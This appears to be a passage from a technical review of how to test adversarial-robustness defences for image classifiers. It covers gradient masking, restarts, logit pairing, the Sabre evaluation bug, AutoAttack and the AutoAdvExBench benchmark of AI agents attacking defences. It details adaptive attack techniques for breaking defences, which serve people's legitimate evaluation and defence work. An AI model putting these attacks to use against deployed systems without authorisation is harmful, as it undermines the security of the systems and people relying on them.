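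*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some training images so that the network later gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM's perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and that a collapsed network has one pathway for the picture and another for the trigger. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet.

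They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a uniform random start and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. The ordinary run collapsed, ending with 80.80% accuracy on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under 10-step PGD. They then added a term to the training loss that pushes each image's perturbation away from the average for its class, which should weaken any shared trigger. This run didn't collapse and ended at 33.99% under PGD. The result supports the trigger explanation, but the extra term also makes the perturbations more varied, which should help under other explanations too.

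Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with a trigger that identifies the label, because such a trigger should differ between classes. The perturbations for different classes were clearly separate in the healthy network but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of the second pathway and argue that a weaker class pattern remains within it.

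The fourth account concerns the network forgetting features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much a network relies on the same features for different classes when it classifies attacked images. With PGD training at 8/255, their score peaked at 25.6 and fell to 9.0 by the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. After a collapse in single-step training, the score was 2.1.

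The collapse may have caused the low score. Wei and colleagues report three points in the single-step run: epoch 10, the most robust version, and a version after the collapse. These points can't show whether the features disappeared before the robustness did. Networks trained only on clean images also have low scores, so a low score may simply mean that a network isn't robust.

In the batch-by-batch records, the gradients lose their alignment before accuracy under PGD falls, which supports loss of linearity as the cause of the collapse. Experiments that try to preserve linearity mostly support this too. GradAlign, which does so directly, gave similar results in all three benchmark runs. ELLE, which also encourages local linearity, is a partial exception. Its CIFAR-10 score in the benchmark was 32.46 ± 25.27%, which would fit two sound runs near 47% and one collapsed run near 3%. This could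 still be consistent with the explanation if ELLE's penalty was too weak to preserve linearity.

These explanations are compatible. A network could acquire a trigger by bending the loss around its training images, and the weights could drift while this happens. But one experiment counts against a small, separate trigger pathway. In a collapsed network with 4.3% accuracy under PGD, Pan restored the pre-collapse weights in the parts that had changed most. Accuracy rose only to 13.3%, far below the healthy network's 40.9%, so the damage was spread widely through the weights.

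## Testing a defence with single-step and random-start attacks

A successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, even if it took little compute. If one gradient step within the budget changes the label of a photograph, the classifier isn't robust on that photograph. But a failed attack is very weak evidence of robustness, because a different attack might still succeed.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if it was likely to succeed against a vulnerable classifier. One of Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 networks labelled 97.9% of images correctly under FGSM and none under a seven-step attack. A network with no robustness can therefore get a near-perfect score against FGSM, so the score does little to separate good defences from bad ones. Random testing has the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random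 tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker would search for it deliberately.

To refute a defence's claim, an attack also has to meet the terms of that claim. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 produces a change with a Euclidean norm of 5.5, so an attack that does this doesn't refute a claim of resistance to changes with a norm of up to 1.5. Refuting a claim of 80% robust accuracy takes more than one mislabelled image, because the attack has to leave fewer than 80% of the test images correctly labelled.

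Attacks can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a lower limit requires a proof. The two limits are sometimes close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST network proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3. Under their attacks, the network still labelled 93.96% of the images correctly, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. Most defences have no useful lower limit, so their true robust accuracy could be anywhere below the measured one.

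### The checklist

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences in 2019, after they and others had broken most of the defences proposed by then. They advise testers never to rely on FGSM alone. Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to demonstrate that networks are nearly linear, and a network can learn to resist it almost perfectly by masking its gradient. FGSM is still useful as one test among several.

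The checklist is long, but these are the items that matter most here:

- State what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change.
- Design attacks for the particular defence, on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. Such an attack is called an adaptive attack.
- Test with attacks that the network didn't train on.
- Include attacks of different kinds, such as a transferred attack, one that uses no gradients and one that sees only the predicted label. Two near-copies, such as PGD with and without its random start, count for little more than one.
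- Double the number of steps and check that the attack doesn't improve. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally stop improving within 1,000 steps.
- Report accuracy on unaltered images, and publish the code and the trained network.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. They expect some worthless defences to pass every item, and they note that the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest of the time, don't satisfy all of them.

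### Comparing attacks with each other

A tester can learn more from several attacks than from the best one alone. An attacker with more information, a larger budget or more computation can always copy what a weaker attacker does. If the stronger attack causes fewer errors, it must have missed some allowed changes to the input that cause errors.

An iterative attack should cause at least as many errors as FGSM. If it causes fewer, either the attack is faulty or the network masks its gradients. A faulty attack may simply be unable to use its full budget. For instance, ten steps of 0.5/255 can't move a pixel by more than 5/255, even if the budget is 8/255. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after every step for a single image, and trying smaller steps if the attack doesn't make steady progress.

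Adding a random start to a single-step attack can make it somewhat weaker or stronger even on a network with reliable gradients. A large increase in the network's errors, as with the adversarially trained Inception v3, is a sign that the gradient at the original image is misleading.

Copying example code can spoil this comparison. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes a library of attacks in which one setting turns PGD's random start on or off. But the library's usage example for R+FGSM sets the number of steps to two, so anyone who copies it will compute two gradients instead of one.

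A transferred attack that causes more errors than a direct one is also a sign of a misleading gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the examples on a network as similar to the target as possible, such as the same network without its defence, and choosing examples that the source network mislabels with high confidence. A transferred attack from a poorly chosen source may fail even if the target is weak.

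Random noise within the perturbation budget should almost never beat a gradient attack. If it does, the gradient attack is doing worse than random guessing. The checklist suggests trying at least 10,000 noise patterns per image, which is practical for about a hundred images. This test adds small noise to photographs and is unrelated to testing a classifier's confidence on images made entirely of noise.

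Gradient-free attacks that use the classifier's outputs to guide their search should also generally do worse than gradient attacks, on average and on nearly every image. But a small advantage for a gradient-free attack isn't conclusive. On all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, an attack based on random search matched or beat the best gradient attack, usually by one to three points. One of the nine was the network with the proven robust accuracy of 93.32%.

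The last check compares accuracy across budgets. At a budget of 0.5, which allows an attacker to turn any image grey, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing. If it stays high, the attack is failing. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. Under single-step attacks, however, accuracy can rise without indicating a problem, as it did on the ordinary Inception v3, because these attacks always use the whole budget and may overshoot.

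### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a defended ten-class network, and all the attacks have the same budget.

| Attack | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| One gradient step | 74% |
| Random start, then one gradient step | 55% |
| Ten gradient steps, no random start | 66% |
| One gradient step, transferred from an undefended network | 48% |
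| 50 gradient steps, ten random restarts | 12% |

Reporting only the first two rows would make the defence look strong, since the attack lowers its accuracy by just 11 points. Adding the random start lowers accuracy by a further 19 points and requires no extra gradient, which suggests that the gradient at the photograph is misleading.

The ten-step attack passes the simplest check because it is more effective than a single step from the original photograph. But it is less effective than a single step from a random start, even though it uses ten times as many gradients. It seems to follow the misleading gradient into a region where further steps don't help.

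The transferred attack's success is another warning, because it uses nothing from the defended network and still causes more errors than every direct attack except the last. In a sound evaluation, direct attacks usually cause more errors than transferred ones, as they did for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

The final row settles the matter. Whatever the reason for the other figures, the network's robust accuracy is at most 12%.

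The limit falls further if the tester scores each image by its worst attack. Let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the network labels image $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a c_a(x_i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_a(x_i)$$

The right side is the lowest figure in the table, while the left side counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack. With 1,000 test images, 120 survive the 50-step attack. If the transferred attack fools 30 of those, robust accuracy is at most 9%. It is 12% only if all 120 also survive every other attack. The table doesn't show which images each attack fooled, so robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 12%.

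### Why restarts help

A restart runs an attack again from a new random starting point. An iterative attack raises the loss from its starting point until it reaches a nearby peak. If the loss has many peaks and only some are high enough to change the label, whether the attack succeeds depends on where it starts. More steps don't help an attack that has already reached a low peak.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all starts leads to a wrong label for a certain image. The probability that at least one of $r$ independent starts succeeds is

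$$1 - (1-p)^r$$

If $p$, the chance that a single start finds the error, is 1%, ten starts find it about 10% of the time, 100 starts 63% of the time, and 1,000 starts almost always. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starts have been effective in practice, but ten would usually miss an error this hard to find.

An image counts as misclassified if any of the runs fools the network. Averaging accuracy over the runs is a mistake, because the average measures how well a single run does. If each run has a 10% chance of fooling the network on any given image, average accuracy stays at 90% for any number of runs, but ten independent runs together reduce accuracy to about 35%. Reports are clearer if they state whether the number of restarts includes the first run, since "ten restarts" usually means ten runs in all.

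The maximum number of gradients per image is the number of steps times the number of runs. In the invented table, the last attack computes up to 500 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. A tester can stop working on an image once the model misclassifies it, so the images that the model keeps classifying correctly take most of the computation.

Adding restarts lowered accuracy much more than adding steps did on a CIFAR-10 network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019). They had adversarially trained the network on small ImageNet pictures before training it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under 20-step PGD and 57.2% under 100-step PGD. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

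The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so part of the drop may be due to the choice of images. But AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks, later gave 54.92% on the full test set. The original test had therefore overestimated the network's robustness by at least 2.5 points, even though more steps had made no difference.

### Logit pairing

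Restarts made a much larger difference to a group of defences called logit pairing. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to a photograph and its adversarial version, and reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different unaltered photographs more similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

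*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested these methods on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The table gives accuracy under PGD on 1,000 test images. The small steps are 0.01 per pixel, and the large ones are about 0.2.

| Training method | 40 small steps, one run | 200 large steps, one run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
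| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

With the default settings in the first column, the two low-compute methods seemed to give substantial robustness. More and larger steps removed nearly half of it, and restarts removed almost all of the rest. The network trained on PGD examples lost only 7 points of accuracy in total.

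Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. On this ten-class problem, a loss above 2.3 means that the right label has a probability below 10%, so another label must be more probable. For some images, only runs with a good starting point exceeded 2.3. Plots of the loss around the images showed many separate peaks, which explains why the result depended on the starting point.

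SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes by comparing the network's outputs at nearby points, had pointed to the logit-squeezing network's weakness with less computation. One run left that network with 54.1% accuracy, 16.5 points lower than default PGD did. On the PGD-trained network, the difference was only 2.3 points. Default PGD was thus a little too weak for every network in the table, and the gap was larger for the poor defences than for the good ones.

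Adversarial logit pairing resisted attacks on MNIST but not on larger images. Another team cut an ImageNet network trained this way to 0.6% accuracy, and Mosbach and colleagues cut a released Tiny ImageNet network from 31.8% to 3.6%. They concluded that the method may add some robustness to adversarial training, but far less than Kannan and colleagues claimed.

### Are random starts wasteful?

Finding an error with ten thousand runs per image takes a lot of computation. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argue that random starts waste computation because they don't use information about the network from earlier runs.

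Their objection doesn't apply to the small pixel noise that PGD starts from. They argue that which noise works well depends on the image and follows no general pattern, and their own attack still adds it. They found a pattern in a different kind of start, one meant to vary the network's outputs. The tester draws a random weight for each logit, takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and starts the main attack from there.

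On 11 defended networks, the weights that led to successful attacks tended to have certain signs, which differed between networks. Liu and colleagues' attack therefore records which weights worked in the first run and favours similar ones in later runs. Before each new run, it also drops some of the images with the lowest loss, which are the least likely to be misclassified. The dropped images count as correctly labelled, so the result is still a valid upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack.

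On the network by Hendrycks and colleagues, this attack reduced robust accuracy to 54.76% with an average of 183 gradients per image. AutoAttack needed about 1,080 gradients per image to reduce it to 54.92%, and 1,000 restarts of 100-step PGD take up to 100,000.

Choosing better starts accounts for only a small part of this on most networks. Compared with random weights, the favoured weights lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on seven of the 11 networks. They helped more on networks where ordinary attacks worked poorly, and the largest drop was from 42.52% to 40.01%. Reversing the favoured weights on that network left accuracy at 55.47%. Random starts are thus an inefficient but fairly safe choice, and a tester limited to a few runs has the most to gain from better starts.

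### The Sabre case

The evaluation of Sabre, a defence that filters each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it, showed several of these warning signs. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the Sabre paper for 2024. Sabre's developers claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

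In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that some of the published figures couldn't be measuring robustness. Sabre had about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough for an attacker to turn every image grey. It was also more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under FGSM. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20-step PGD.

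The cause was a mistake in the test code, which used a technique meant for filters without a usable gradient. The technique makes the attack treat the filter as if it left the image unchanged. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, so the technique replaced that gradient with a poor approximation. Carlini removed the technique by editing one line, and accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

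Sabre's developers then changed the code three times, and Carlini attacked each version:

1. The developers added a step that rounded the pixel values. The code was supposed to give the rounding a usable gradient, but the gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. With the gradient corrected, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, using a network that Carlini had trained with the developers' code. On MNIST, where the rounding made every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded on only 21% of images. This was still worse for the defence than the 13% that earlier researchers had reported for rounding alone.
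2. The next version rounded values without any substitute gradient. The gradient was zero, PGD couldn't move, and accuracy appeared to be 90% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy was 0%.
3. The last version had no rounding. PGD raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

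The developers had replied to an early copy of Carlini's criticisms. They said Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which can make attacked inputs easier to classify than clean ones. They accepted that an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can defeat any classifier, but said a particular attack was not guaranteed to find the necessary change. They also said iterative attacks can do worse than FGSM because the usual code keeps altering inputs the network already misclassifies. They considered attacks that don't use gradients outside the scope of the paper.

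The filtering may work as they describe, but robust accuracy still can't exceed accuracy on clean inputs, because an attacker can always submit the input unaltered. In their answer about the grey image, they effectively concede that 92.66% measures the failure of an attack. Their point about inputs that are already misclassified is fair, but scoring each input by its worst result, including the result without an attack, removes the problem. Carlini replied to the last point that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it.

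They also disagreed about the term "adaptive attack". The developers had used it to mean choosing, for each input, the most effective of several existing attacks. Carlini insisted on the usual meaning, an attack designed specifically against the defence being tested. The developers said they had left such attacks for future work.

### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein created AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to choose settings for each defence. It combines four attacks:

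- A version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, returning each time to the best image found so far. It raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
- The same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest logits.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

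The loss in the second attack avoids the rounding errors that extreme confidence causes in the cross-entropy gradient. A network can reach such confidence by multiplying all its logits by a large number, which doesn't change any label. Croce and Hein divide the gap between the leading logits by another gap, so that the multiplication cancels out. In its untargeted form, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

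where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under the version with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the version with the new loss.

The gradient-free attack, Square Attack, is sometimes the most effective. Another CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB fooled it on no additional images, and the best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 32.34%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Accuracy was 18.50% when an image counted as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under every attack.

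Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defended networks without adjusting it to any of them. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark, citing its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic checks that the attacks have run long enough. RobustBench, a public benchmark, uses it to rank defences. The RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 networks in 2022 and listed both their accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone had found, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

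That second column is needed because AutoAttack isn't adaptive. Croce and Hein themselves recommend it as a minimum test. Sabre's developers had run AutoAttack and found that it succeeded no more often than PGD, yet a one-line correction to the test code reduced accuracy to zero. An adaptive attacker would have investigated why the gradients weren't working.

In adaptive testing, the tester changes the attack to suit the defence. If a defence makes random choices, the tester averages the gradient over many of them, and can first check that the attack works with the randomness switched off. If part of a defence has no gradient, the tester replaces it with a smooth approximation while computing the attack. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking the network with its main defence removed. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

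### AI agents as testers

Much of this work is programming, and researchers have begun to give it to AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises for students. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it succeeded if its attack cut accuracy by more than half.

The researchers divided the task into four stages. In the third, the agent uses FGSM to check that the gradient is useful before building an iterative attack. The best agent on the published defences used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

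| Stage | Published defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Make a working iterative attack | 11 |

FGSM is well suited to early testing of a defence because, if it fails, the programmer should examine the gradient before spending time on longer attacks. In one case, the agent had written a made-up gradient that returned only the sum of the pixels. However, a successful FGSM attack doesn't guarantee that an attack with many steps will work. When a defence's gradient allowed the agent to take steps but those steps didn't lead to errors, the agent never found the right remedy.

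The agent that did best on the student exercises used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 75% of them, but it broke only about 13% of the published defences. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the published defences. These results date from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so current agents could probably break more.

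An agent's failure to break a defence is even weaker evidence of robustness than an expert's failure. In the first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated release of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

Newer agents can carry out a written test plan reliably, so the quality of the plan matters more. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, had agents audit models that predict medical outcomes from patient records. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs with perfect scores. The plan's main gradient-based test was FGSM, and the models described as hardened had been trained on FGSM examples. The perfect scores mean that the agents followed the plan correctly, but the plan has the flaw that Carlini and colleagues warned about in 2019.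 A hardened model could therefore pass the audit and still fail under an iterative attack.
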